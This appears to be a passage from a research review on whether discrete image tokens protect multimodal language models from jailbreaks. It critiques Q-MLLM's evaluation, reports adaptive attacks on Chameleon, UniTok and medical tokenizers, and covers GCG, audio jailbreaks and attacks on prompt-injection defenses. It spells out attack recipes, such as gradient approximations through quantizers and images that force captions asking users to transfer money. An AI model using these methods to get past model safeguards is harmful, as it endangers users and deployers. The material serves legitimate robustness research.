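The quantizers reduce accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model correctly reports which objects are in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 averages 83.3 across the test's three parts (84.1, 83.6 and 82.3), while the 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM averages 78.9 (78.2, 79.9 and 78.5). On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, Q-MLLM does better than LLaVA-1.5, with 66.2% against 61.2%. Fine-tuning on a newer dataset brought the POPE scores back to LLaVA's level, but Zhao and colleagues did not report security tests for the improved versions.

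### The explanation from blocked gradients

Zhao and colleagues attribute the ImgJP result mainly to the quantizer's effect on the attacker's gradients. They write that the quantizer applies a stop-gradient during backpropagation, "fundamentally blocking the end-to-end gradient path" that the attack needs. On the model's download page, they list the stop-gradient first among the defense mechanisms.

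A stop-gradient can't protect a model from a white-box attacker. It is an instruction to the software that computes derivatives and has no effect on the model's answers, so an attacker who holds the weights can delete it. Zhao and colleagues had to get around it themselves, because in the first training stage the captioning loss has to adjust the projection, which comes before the codebook. They used what they call a gradient approximation technique to pass the gradient back to the projection. As with other learned codebooks, an attacker can use the training approximation to compute gradients from the answer back to the pixels.

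Zhao and colleagues do not say whether ImgJP and VAA used that route in their tests. The loss curves they publish give a clue. They attacked Q-MLLM with one request, about designing a weapon for an assassination, for 2,000 iterations at three step sizes:

- With steps of 1/255, the loss fell for about 250 iterations and then stopped improving.
- With steps of 4/255, it changed more and took about 500 iterations to settle.
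- With steps of 0.5/255, it barely moved and settled at a much higher value.

On LLaVA-1.5, by comparison, the loss fell steadily and was below 50 after 500 iterations.

If the gradient had been exactly zero, the image would never have changed and all three curves would be flat. The loss did fall, so some gradient must have reached the pixels, most likely because the straight-through estimator from training was still active when the designers ran the attack. This explanation is more favorable to the defense than the designers' own account, because it means that an attack with an approximate gradient made some progress and then stopped improving.

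The dependence on step size suggests that the optimizer was the problem. Over 2,000 iterations, steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel by up to 1,000/255, nearly four times the range from black to white. This counters Zhao and colleagues' argument that small steps never carry a vector as far as the next codeword. If the estimated direction stays steady, an unlimited attacker will eventually push the vectors across a boundary, as in the one-pixel example with the straight-through estimator. If the final loss depends on the step size, at least two of the three runs ended well short of the best image available, and probably all three did.

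The straight-through estimator may also be a poor choice for this quantizer, because it works only if the output resembles the input. A codebook of 16,000 entries is sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the nearest codeword may be quite far from the vector it replaces. An attacker could use a weighted mix of codewords for the backward pass instead:

q̂(h) = Σ_k w_k e_k, where w_k is proportional to exp(−‖h − e_k‖² / T)

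The temperature T sets how sharply the mix favors the nearest codeword. With codewords at 0 and 4, a vector at 1.5 and T = 4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the mix is about 1.08. Moving the vector to 1.6 raises the mix to about 1.24, while the real quantizer returns 0 both times. The attacker can therefore use the mix to find which codeword is within reach and in which direction it lies. Zhao and colleagues report no attack of this kind. They ran ImgJP and VAA as originally designed, changing only the step size.

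An adaptive attack would also have to account for the lookup table, which the published inference procedure applies to every image. An optimized image might be able to jailbreak the language model but still fail because its summary vector maps to a harmful codeword. The attacker could avoid this by adding a loss term that keeps the summary vector near a harmless codeword. None of the reported jailbreak results separates refusals triggered by the lookup table from refusals by the language model, so even the 100% result can't be attributed to the patch codebook alone.

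Some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed can't be checked here. Transferred attacks can't be compared with white-box attacks because Zhao and colleagues did not report testing Q-MLLM on images optimized against LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same kind of encoder. Another sign is a success rate that stays the same as the perturbation budget grows. Q-MLLM's 100% at 8/255, at 16/255 and with no limit fits, but a model that no image can jailbreak would produce the same results.

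Acceptance at a security conference doesn't establish that a defense is robust either. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, re-examined Sabre, a defense for image classifiers that another leading security conference had accepted. The original evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking, caused by a bug. After Carlini corrected one line of code, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then added a new component, but changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline.

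No independent re-test of Q-MLLM seems to have appeared by December 2026. Zhao and colleagues have since released a second version built on UniTok, and they report 98.4% against jailbreaks and 78.4% on toxic images for it. UniTok is one of the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked.

### What an unlimited jailbreak attack has to find

The failure of an unlimited attack is weaker evidence against Q-MLLM than it would be against a classifier. There is always an input that fools a classifier, but there may be no image that jailbreaks a language model. The model might refuse a typed request for bomb-making instructions whatever picture comes with it, in which case even a perfect search would find nothing. The unlimited ImgJP attack also failed on 26.2% of requests to the undefended LLaVA-1.5.

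It is not known whether Q-MLLM is such a model. The attacker can choose among 16,000 codewords at each of 576 positions, provided that some image produces them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this restriction makes a jailbreak much harder to construct. The restriction probably helps, but text attacks such as GCG succeed with a vocabulary of similar size and far fewer positions.

The designers acknowledge that they did not test gradient-free attacks, such as Square Attack, and say they can't guarantee robustness against them. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It never uses the quantizer's derivative, so a flat response to small changes hinders it only if its random changes are too small to alter any codes. Running such an attack would have directly tested the blocked-gradient explanation.

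So far, the results show that unmodified published attack code fails against Q-MLLM. This has some value against attackers who only reuse existing tools, but much less against the white-box attacker Zhao and colleagues set out to stop.

### How much is ordinary refusal

A defense success rate counts every refusal, including refusals that would have happened without the defense. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM the harmful requests as text with no image:

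| Requests | No image | With the attack image |
|---|---|---|
| VAA | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | 100 | 96.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 100 | 96.5 |
| ImgJP (AdvBench) | not reported | 100 |

The two VAA figures are identical, and the one failure under attack was a request that the model also answered without an adversarial image. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the base model, not the quantizer. They edited the language model to refuse that request, which raised the score to 100%. Their reading is fair, but the control also shows that the language model already refuses almost everything, so the defense only has to preserve these refusals.

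LLaVA-1.5 has no such row, so its 50% under VAA could reflect a strong attack or a language model that refuses less to begin with. The tests in *VLM-GUARD* and *PolyJailbreak* point partly to the second, since LLaVA-1.5 also answered some harmful requests there in plain text. Zhao and colleagues describe Q-MLLM's language model as Llama 2, whereas LLaVA-1.5 and all the competing defenses use Vicuna. (The reference they give for Llama 2 is the one for Vicuna, which itself derives from Llama 2, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.)

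CAT changes only the language model's training and leaves every visual token continuous, yet it raised defense success against unlimited ImgJP from 26.2% to 83.1%, so the language model can matter a great deal. The best evidence that the quantizers themselves help comes from InstructBLIP, where the rate rose from 33.2% to 100%. But the quantized version went through new training, and Zhao and colleagues report no text-only control for either version. A cleaner experiment would train Q-MLLM again without the patch codebook, keep everything else unchanged, and run the same attacks on both versions.

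The FigStep and MM-SafetyBench rows show the opposite pattern to VAA. Q-MLLM refused all of these requests as text but answered about 3.5% when the harmful content came in a picture. Attackers can therefore find images that get past its refusals, even without gradients. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of quantization. However, these attacks differ from ImgJP, which leaves the harmful request in the text, where the model can recognize it more easily.

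Q-MLLM's designers suggest that quantization helps against these pictures by degrading the harmful content. This is doubtful for FigStep, because the attack only works if the model can read the typed words, and Q-MLLM still reads almost as well as LLaVA-1.5. It scores 19.4 for reading text in images on MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, while LLaVA-1.5 scores 21.2. Such a small loss is unlikely to explain why the failure rate on FigStep fell from 57% to 3.4%. The lookup table or a more cautious language model is a more likely cause.

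### DEFEAT: a codebook with adversarial training

*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEFEAT, which uses a codebook to protect CLIP when it classifies images. CLIP computes a vector for the image and one for a short text about each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector is closest. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors, while its image and text encoders stay frozen. Earlier defenses, including APT and FAP, trained these vectors on attacked images. DEFEAT does too, and adds a codebook on the image side.

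Paper Notes' *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, a machine-written summary of the paper, describes the design in detail. A quantizer replaces each patch vector from CLIP's last layer with its nearest codeword, and a decoder reconstructs the patch vectors from the codewords. A trained matrix then combines them into a single image vector. The classifier computes one set of class probabilities from this vector and another from CLIP's original, unrounded image vector, and averages the two:

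p = (p_quantized + p_original) / 2

Half of the prediction therefore still depends on continuous features. If the quantized branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and an attack lowers the original branch's probability to 0.1, the average is 0.35, so a two-class classifier gets the image wrong even though the quantized branch was right. The designers keep the original branch because the quantized features are less accurate on ordinary images.

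The main experiment used 16 training images per class and a budget of 4/255. The figures are averages over 11 datasets, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with fixed prompts | 33.67 | 10.79 |
| APT | 51.08 | 20.26 |
| FAP | 50.50 | 19.82 |
| DEFEAT | 50.98 | 36.05 |

DEFEAT is about as accurate as the two earlier methods and nearly 16 percentage points more robust. Its lead is smaller when the test images come from a different source than the training images. After training on ImageNet, it averaged 10.96% robust accuracy on the other sources, compared with 7.65% for APT.

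A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of rounding. With continuous features, an attack reduced accuracy from 19.44% to 11.21%. With quantized features, it reduced accuracy from 17.90% to 12.90%. Quantization therefore raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points. Rounding pixels instead of features gave 9.26% accuracy and no robustness. The setting differs from that of the 11-dataset averages, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but rounding on its own seems to account for little of the 16-point gain.

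The rest could come from several other changes. APT trains only the prompt vectors on attacked images, whereas DEFEAT also trains a quantizer, a decoder and a matrix on them, so adversarial training can adjust more parameters. DEFEAT also penalizes trained prompts for drifting from the hand-written ones, and its designers found that this penalty improves robustness by itself. Two tests would separate the contributions of rounding and adversarial training. One would train the same module on attacked images without the rounding step, and the other would train the full module only on clean images. The ablations that Paper Notes describes include neither test.

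The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and random starting points, a reasonable standard choice. The straight-through estimator that trains the quantizer could also pass the attack's gradients through it. However, the summary's formula for the attacked images includes the prompts and the correct label but does not show whether the loss is computed through the quantized branch. If the loss uses only the original branch, the quantized branch was tested on images made to fool a different classifier, much like the transferred images in older tests. Paper Notes also lists the lack of an attack designed for the quantizer as a limitation.

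Training and testing with the same kind of attack carries a further risk, which DEFEAT's first author examined in a later paper. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that as adversarial prompt tuning continues, the loss on attacked images stays stable for the classes used in training but rises for new ones. They think the model learns to recognize the particular patterns that the attack algorithm produces on the training classes. Their remedy, which needs no codebook, trains additional "decoy" prompts to pick up those patterns and keeps the main prompt away from them. They studied adversarial prompt tuning in general, but DEFEAT also trains on images from a short version of the attack later used to test it.

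DEFEAT offers a better explanation for its robustness than blocked gradients. It argues that a clean patch and its attacked version often map to the same codeword, which removes the change. Counting how many codes an attack changes would test this directly. However, much of the robustness may come from the encoder, because DEFEAT starts with one already adversarially trained with TeCoA. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' experiment with TiTok, this kind of training was enough to keep the codes from changing.

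## Adaptive attacks on models with discrete image tokens

Q-MLLM and DEFEAT report no attack built specifically to get through their quantizers. Other researchers have built such attacks against models whose image tokens are discrete for reasons unrelated to security. These models also receive an image only as entries from a finite list, so the attacks should have failed if a finite list were enough to stop an attacker.

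### A continuous stand-in for Chameleon's tokenizer

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando et al., 2024) attacks Meta's Chameleon. The language model receives only the index of each codeword that Chameleon's quantizer picks, and uses it to look up one of its own embeddings, as it would for a word. An attacker can't treat this step as the identity function, because the encoder's vector and the language model's embedding belong to different spaces.

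The attack replaces the whole step with a "tokenizer shortcut", a continuous function that approximates it, so that gradients can flow from the answer back to the pixels. The shortcut comes in two forms. The embedding shortcut takes the encoder's vector and directly predicts the embedding the language model would have looked up. Its output need not match the embedding of any actual code.

The one-hot shortcut stays closer to the real tokenizer. It gives every code k a score s_k, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and mixes the language model's embeddings u_k in those proportions:

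w_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), input = Σ_k w_k u_k

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0 (a "one-hot" list), the mix is exactly the embedding of one code. The temperature T controls how close the weights are to one-hot.

Suppose the tokenizer has two codes, with embeddings 0 and 10, and the shortcut scores them 2 and 1. The real tokenizer would pick the first code and pass on 0. At T = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the language model receives 2.69, which no image could produce through the real tokenizer. An optimizer may find an image that works only because of such in-between values, and that attack fails when the real tokenizer is used. At T = 0.1 the mix is about 0.0005, which is almost the real input. However, the second code's weight is about 430 times less sensitive to a change in its score, so the gradient gives little information about any patch that isn't already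 close to switching codes. A low temperature therefore makes the attack more faithful to the deployed model but harder to optimize.

### With and without the real tokenizer

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Chameleon answered, first with the shortcut in the model and then with the real tokenizer restored.

| Attack | Model with the shortcut | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
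| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0 |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Optimized text | not applicable | 63.8 |

Attacks using the two shortcuts work equally well while the shortcuts remain in the model, but only the one-hot images still work once the quantizer is restored. The shortcuts' designs may explain this difference. The embedding shortcut lets the optimizer use vectors that don't correspond to any code, and rounding removes their effect. The one-hot shortcut at least restricts the optimizer to mixtures of real codes.

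The paper's headline success rate of 72.5% comes from a universal image, a single image used with many requests, which Rando and colleagues optimized through the embedding shortcut. Images made with that shortcut scored 0% on the real tokenizer in the comparison above. The 72.5% therefore applies only to a version of Chameleon that nobody deploys, in which a continuous function replaces the quantizer. The paper's conclusion that jailbreak images outperform optimized text has the same limitation, since the best images did worse than text on the unmodified model.

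The 47.5% result matters most for discretization because ordinary pixels went through the real encoder and quantizer, and the language model still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 80 requests, so 47.5% would be 38 harmful answers and 63.8% would be 51. That is a small sample, but 38 successes are enough to show that a finite list of codes doesn't stop jailbreak images.

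It is also a lower bound, since a better attack could only raise it. An image optimized against a model with a shortcut is optimized against a slightly different model from the real one. Running the real tokenizer in the forward pass, as BPDA does, might make the attack stronger.

Rounding reduced the attack success rate from 71.3% to 47.5%, or by about a third, which also gives some support to the defenders' side. This comparison kept the encoder, language model and safety training the same, which the comparisons of images and text could not do. Part of the reduction may reflect the mismatch between the shortcut and the tokenizer rather than real protection, so the true benefit could be smaller.

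### Cost, detection and a defense trained on text

Discrete image tokens also did not make attacks as computationally demanding to find as expected. The image attack used about a third as much computation as the text attack, although it optimized about 50 times as many tokens. If the one-hot version uses as much computation as the others, then the image attack took less than half as much computation per success as the text attack, even on the unmodified model. The attacker did not have to try substitutions one at a time, because the pixels behind the tokens still have a usable approximate gradient.

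Image attacks can also evade perplexity filters, a simple defense that works against many text attacks. Perplexity measures how improbable a sequence is under a language model. Text optimized by a search such as GCG usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is high and a filter can reject it. In an image attack, the typed request can stay in plain English, so a filter that checks only the text has nothing unusual to detect.

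The Circuit Breakers defense did better. It trains a language model to disrupt its own internal states when they start to lead towards harmful output. Rando and colleagues found that a version trained only on text attacks also worked against their adversarial images. The protected and unprotected models used the same quantizer, so the improvement came from the language model's training. Such a defense acts on the output the model is about to produce, so it matters less whether the attack arrives as words, codes or continuous vectors.

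The images did not transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same for continuous models, so the failure to transfer is probably a limitation of the attacks of that period and not a benefit of discrete tokens.

### Moving the vectors before the quantizer rounds them

In a broader study published in February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked TiTok, FlexTok (a tokenizer that can vary the number of codes it uses for an image) and UniTok. UniTok gives each position in the image eight codes, one from each of eight 4,096-entry codebooks, so each position carries 96 bits.

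Their simpler attack ignores the codes altogether. If h_i(x) is the encoder's vector at position i, before rounding, the attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

maximize Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖², with no pixel changed by more than ε

Every step from the pixels to h_i is differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the quantizer. Nor does the attacker need the codebook, the language model or the right answer. The attacker hopes to push a vector far enough that the quantizer maps it to a codeword with a different meaning. The attack optimizes δ with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

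The attack can measure the distance before or after rounding. The gradients are the same in both cases because they use the straight-through estimator, but APGD also uses the value of the distance to decide which image to keep. On a small model built on TiTok, measuring before rounding left 37.8% of images correctly classified at a budget of 4/255, while measuring after rounding left 50.2%. The model was the same, so the 12-point difference is entirely due to the attack, and reporting only the weaker version's result would overstate the model's robustness.

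### Attacking the whole model

The stronger, end-to-end attack uses the straight-through estimator to carry gradients through the quantizer and directly optimizes for a wrong answer. For classification, the researchers used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. For questions about images, they combined three attacks. One pushed the model away from the correct answer, and the other two pushed it towards the fixed answers "maybe" and "word". The table gives average accuracy in percent. FuseLIP matches images with text and uses TiTok as its tokenizer, and UniTok-MLLM is a chat model that combines UniTok with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

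| Model and task | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification (three datasets) | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval (four datasets) | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| UniTok-MLLM, questions about images (three datasets) | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Attacks with a budget of only 2/255 reduced UniTok's classification accuracy to zero on all three datasets. Its eight codebooks provided no measurable protection, and the zero gradient did not noticeably hinder the attacker. This result is directly relevant to the second version of Q-MLLM, which uses UniTok, although Q-MLLM trains other components around it and has a different task.

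The gap between the two attacks is also instructive. On Imagenette's ten easy classes, the version of FuseLIP in the table still classified 70.5% of images correctly at 2/255 under the simpler attack. Under the end-to-end attack it classified 2.6%. The chat model's average accuracy on questions fell to 39.2% and 34.9% at the two budgets under the simpler attack, and to 10.0% and 6.4% under the stronger one. (A model can often guess the answer to a question such as "Is the sky blue?" without the image, so an attack that only scrambles the image can't bring accuracy down to zero.)

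When UniTok was used as a classifier, though, the simpler attack alone reduced ImageNet accuracy from 67.3% to 0% at 2/255, without using any labels. Anyone who downloads the public tokenizer can run this attack, even if the model that uses the tokenizer is secret.

### Choosing what the model says

Attackers usually want a particular output. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to force UniTok-MLLM to write captions of their choice, using two methods, each with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 2,000 iterations.

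In the first, they picked a second photograph and moved the encoder's vectors for the original towards those of the second. The optimization did not use the language model. The model then described the second photograph. For example, it captioned a picture of fruit on a glass stand as a Samoyed dog at rest, and a train at a station as a panda in a zoo.

In the second, they chose a sentence and used gradients from the whole model to make it the most likely caption. A photograph of zebras under a rainbow produced an insult to the user, one of a tennis player produced advice to sell stocks because markets were crashing, and one of a pedestrian produced a request to transfer money to an account number. These are a handful of published examples without a success rate, so they show that such images exist but not how often the method works.

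The two methods affect the image's codes differently. In a related experiment on classification, the researchers used UniTok's decoder to turn the attacked codes back into pictures. The first method left visible traces of the target image in the decoded picture. With the second, the picture still looked like the original and a classifier labeled it correctly, even though the attacked input got the wrong label. So the codes from the second method still held enough information to reconstruct the original scene, but they also carried something that misled the classifier. A defense that checks whether the codes decode to a sensible picture would miss the second method.

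### Codes can change without changing the answer

Even the failed attacks on TiTok changed nearly all of its codes, so the number of changed codes is a poor measure of harm. Neighboring codewords can stand for almost the same visual detail.

In November 2026, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* by comparing two attacks that push the encoder's vectors across the boundaries between codes. The first attack gets no further reward once a code has changed, while the second keeps pushing. They attacked LLaVA-Med, a medical chat model whose image encoder is MedITok, a tokenizer with the same architecture as UniTok but trained on medical images. The attacker used only the public tokenizer and did not see the questions.

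The table covers 99 image-question pairs that the model answered correctly before the attack. Each question was about the type of scan or the body part shown. "Distance" is how far the vectors moved before rounding.

| Attack | Budget | Codes changed | Distance | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the boundary | 2/255 | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| Stops at the boundary | 8/255 | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
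| Keeps pushing | 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| Keeps pushing | 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| Keeps pushing | 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 74.6% | not reported | 98% |

When every code had changed, the model got either 98% or 1% of the answers right, depending on how far the vectors had moved. (The budget applies to values scaled from −1 to 1, so 8/255 here may correspond to only 4/255 on the usual scale.) Under the second attack, the model described chest X-rays and photographs of the retina as showing the abdomen. It also labeled as benign all six malignant skin lesions that it had previously recognized as malignant. The samples have only 20 images per dataset, but a small sample is enough to show a difference as large as 98% versus 1%.

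A large margin around a codeword therefore helps only until the attacker can push the encoder's output vector across it. After that, the damage depends on how much further the attacker can move the vector, which depends on the encoder and not on the codebook.

Loughzali and colleagues also compared MedITok with UniTok, using a simple classifier that reads the quantized features. They measured its performance as AUC, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every diseased image above every healthy one and 0.5 if it guesses. At a budget of 2/255, the attack that keeps pushing reduced AUC from 0.919 to 0.239 with MedITok, but only from 0.907 to 0.721 with UniTok. The two tokenizers quantize in the same way and differ mainly in their training data. Their robustness must therefore depend heavily on what the encoder and codebooks learned, not just on the output being discrete.

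A tokenizer can also look robust because the attack had the wrong target. In the same test, the performance of VQ-16, a tokenizer with a single codebook, fell only from 0.863 to 0.836, even though 98% of its codes changed. But some systems classify an image reconstructed from the codes. When the researchers used the correct labels to optimize an attack on this kind of system, AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.005.

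### Retraining only the encoder

Since the damage depends on how far the encoder's vectors move, a natural remedy is to train the encoder to keep them still. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this by running their simpler attack during training and minimizing the damage it caused:

minimize over the new encoder: the largest value of Σ_i ‖h_i^new(x + δ) − h_i^orig(x)‖² within the budget

The target h_i^orig(x) is the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image. The new encoder therefore learns to give an attacked image the same vectors that the original encoder gave the unaltered one, so the rest of the system can use it without retraining. Training took one pass through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image, and left the codebooks and the language model unchanged.

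They then repeated the end-to-end attacks. The table gives UniTok's average accuracy in percent for encoders trained with different budgets.

| Training budget | Classification: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 45.2 | 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |
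| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

Training at 8/255 raised the chat model's accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 6.4% to 39.4%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 66.9% to 59.1%. The tradeoff was worse on harder tasks such as ImageNet, where ordinary accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.3% and the model classified only 23.6% of images correctly under a 4/255 attack. Training at 16/255 gave worse results than training at 12/255 on every reported measure, so training the encoder against larger perturbations eventually stops helping. The retrained model also still described the zebras, the tennis player and the pedestrian where the original model produced the attackers' sentences.

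The same codebooks gave no protection with the original encoder, so the robustness comes from adversarial training of the encoder, as it did with TiTok. The training method adapts an earlier one for CLIP, whose output is continuous, so it doesn't depend on a codebook.

The codebook may still help a little once the encoder is stable. If an attacked vector stays near the original, rounding can remove the remaining difference, whereas a continuous model would pass it on. This may be why the simpler attack no longer changed any of the retrained TiTok's codes. However, after the same training at 8/255, the end-to-end attack at 4/255 still reduced FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.6% to 48.8%. Identical codes would have produced identical answers, so that attack must have changed some codes, and the perfect stability holds only for the attack used in training. Comparing the discrete model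 with a continuous one trained in the same way would show how much the rounding adds, but no one has done this.

Training for one task gave more robustness on that task but damaged the tokenizer for others. Training TiTok's encoder, codebook and classifier together on attacked Imagenette images brought accuracy under attack at 2/255 to 79.4%. But on two tests that combine images and text, accuracy without an attack fell to 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with around 60% after training the encoder alone.

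Retraining the encoder does not always work. Loughzali and colleagues tried a related method with only 128 training images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. The encoders held up well against the kind of attack used in training, with an average AUC between 0.800 and 0.915. When the attacker instead optimized for a wrong diagnosis, using a straight-through estimate, AUC fell to about zero on every tokenizer with a learned codebook. The small training set is the most obvious explanation for why these results differ from the earlier ones, but the training objective and the task also differed.

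The same researchers tried adding noise at the quantization step and taking a majority vote over repeated draws. This mathematically guarantees that the answer stays the same within some distance, but not that it is correct. For one tokenizer, the guarantee covered at least 98% of images in two of the datasets, but the accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing between two diagnoses.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

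Most of these experiments measure mistakes, such as a wrong label or a false description of a scan. These mistakes show that the attack got past the quantizer, but a jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's training to refuse. UniTok-MLLM's forced captions come closer to a jailbreak, since many jailbreaks work by making the model begin its reply with a sentence that accepts the request. But the captioning request was harmless, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not run a standard jailbreak benchmark. Apart from tests by Q-MLLM's designers, the 47.5% on Chameleon seems to be the only published rate of harmful answers for optimized images that pass through a real discrete tokenizer.

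Speech models provide a useful parallel, because many of them also convert their input to codes. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked SpeechGPT, which turns speech into a sequence of codes and handles them like words. Their attack has three steps:

1. Convert a spoken harmful request to codes and add 200 random codes at the end.
2. At each added position, try several replacements and keep the one that makes the desired answer most likely. Repeat until the model complies.
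3. Generate audio from the finished sequence, then adjust a layer of noise until the tokenizer converts the audio back to the intended codes.

The search took about 363 rounds on average. It used only the value of the language model's loss, not its gradients, so a flat quantizer could not have hindered it. SpeechGPT complied with 89% of the requests, compared with 23% when they were simply spoken. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because wrapping the request in a fictional story already achieved 75%, so SpeechGPT's refusals were easy to get around anyway. But in the third step, the attackers were able to find speech input that produced a chosen sequence of codes. This is relevant to Q-MLLM, whose designers rely partly on the difficulty of finding such an input, though the result covers only speech.

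Newer audio attacks work on models with discrete, continuous or mixed inputs. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models covering all three designs and took control of every one, with average success rates of 79% to 96%.

For images, the missing experiment is an end-to-end attack, with the real tokenizer in the forward pass, on a discrete-token chat model that reliably refuses harmful text, followed by a count of the harmful answers. One obstacle is a shortage of suitable models. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the robustness of 18 open-weight vision-language models in October 2026, and none used a single tokenizer for both images and text.

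## Jailbreaks through text and through image meaning

Attackers get past most text defenses, even though text is already discrete. On some models, images also work better than text for jailbreaks when nobody has optimized their pixels. These results suggest that continuous inputs are not the main reason that images jailbreak models.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The text attacks of early 2023 failed largely because they searched badly. A few weeks later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and looks for the tokens that minimize

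L = −log p(target | request, suffix)

The target is the opening of an answer that complies. A token can't change by a small amount, but the model represents it as an embedding e, and the attacker can compute the gradient of L with respect to e. This gives an estimate of what would happen if another token, with embedding e′, took its place:

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ ∇L · (e′ − e)

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 1, the loss is 5 and the gradient is 2. For replacement tokens at −1, 0 and 3, the estimated changes in loss are −4, −2 and +4. The attacker discards the token at 3 and runs the model on the other two. If the real loss is 5.5 for the token at −1 and 4.2 for the token at 0, the attacker picks the token at 0, although its estimated loss was higher.

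At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising token swaps for each of the 20 positions, draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 640,000 possible swaps, so the gradient saves a lot of work even when it is inaccurate. Attacks on quantizers work the same way when they combine an approximate gradient with the real forward pass.

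Zou and colleagues compared GCG with earlier methods on Vicuna-7B, measuring how often each made the model produce an exact harmful sentence. GBDA, one of the two methods behind the poor text results of early 2023, succeeded on 0% of sentences. AutoPrompt, which is nearly identical to GCG but chooses in advance which single token to change at each step, succeeded on 25%, and GCG succeeded on 88%. All three used the same model and number of tokens, so the gain came from the search method.

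A single GCG suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests also worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2. By trying several suffixes, attackers got answers to 86.6% of requests from GPT-3.5 and 46.9% from GPT-4, but only 2.1% from Claude 2, without ever using the target's weights. These models are long out of date, and GCG is no longer the strongest text attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares it with TAP, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another. TAP did significantly better without access to the weights, and GCG's suffixes did not transfer from one model family to another.

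### Adaptive attacks on text defenses

Many recent text defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak, and the model has to detect that an instruction comes from the wrong source. Both attacks test whether a discrete input stops a determined attacker.

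In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses of both kinds. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose an attack to suit each defense, usually a language model that proposed texts and improved them using feedback from the target.

| Defense | Approach | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the user's own instructions | Above 95% |
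| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
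| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Meta-SecAlign had allowed only 2% of attacks on a static benchmark. Circuit Breakers had held up against the adversarial images made for Chameleon, but that result probably reflects the images more than the defense. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded on every case.

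In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model with access only to the target's visible outputs. They found that leading prompt-injection defenses were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

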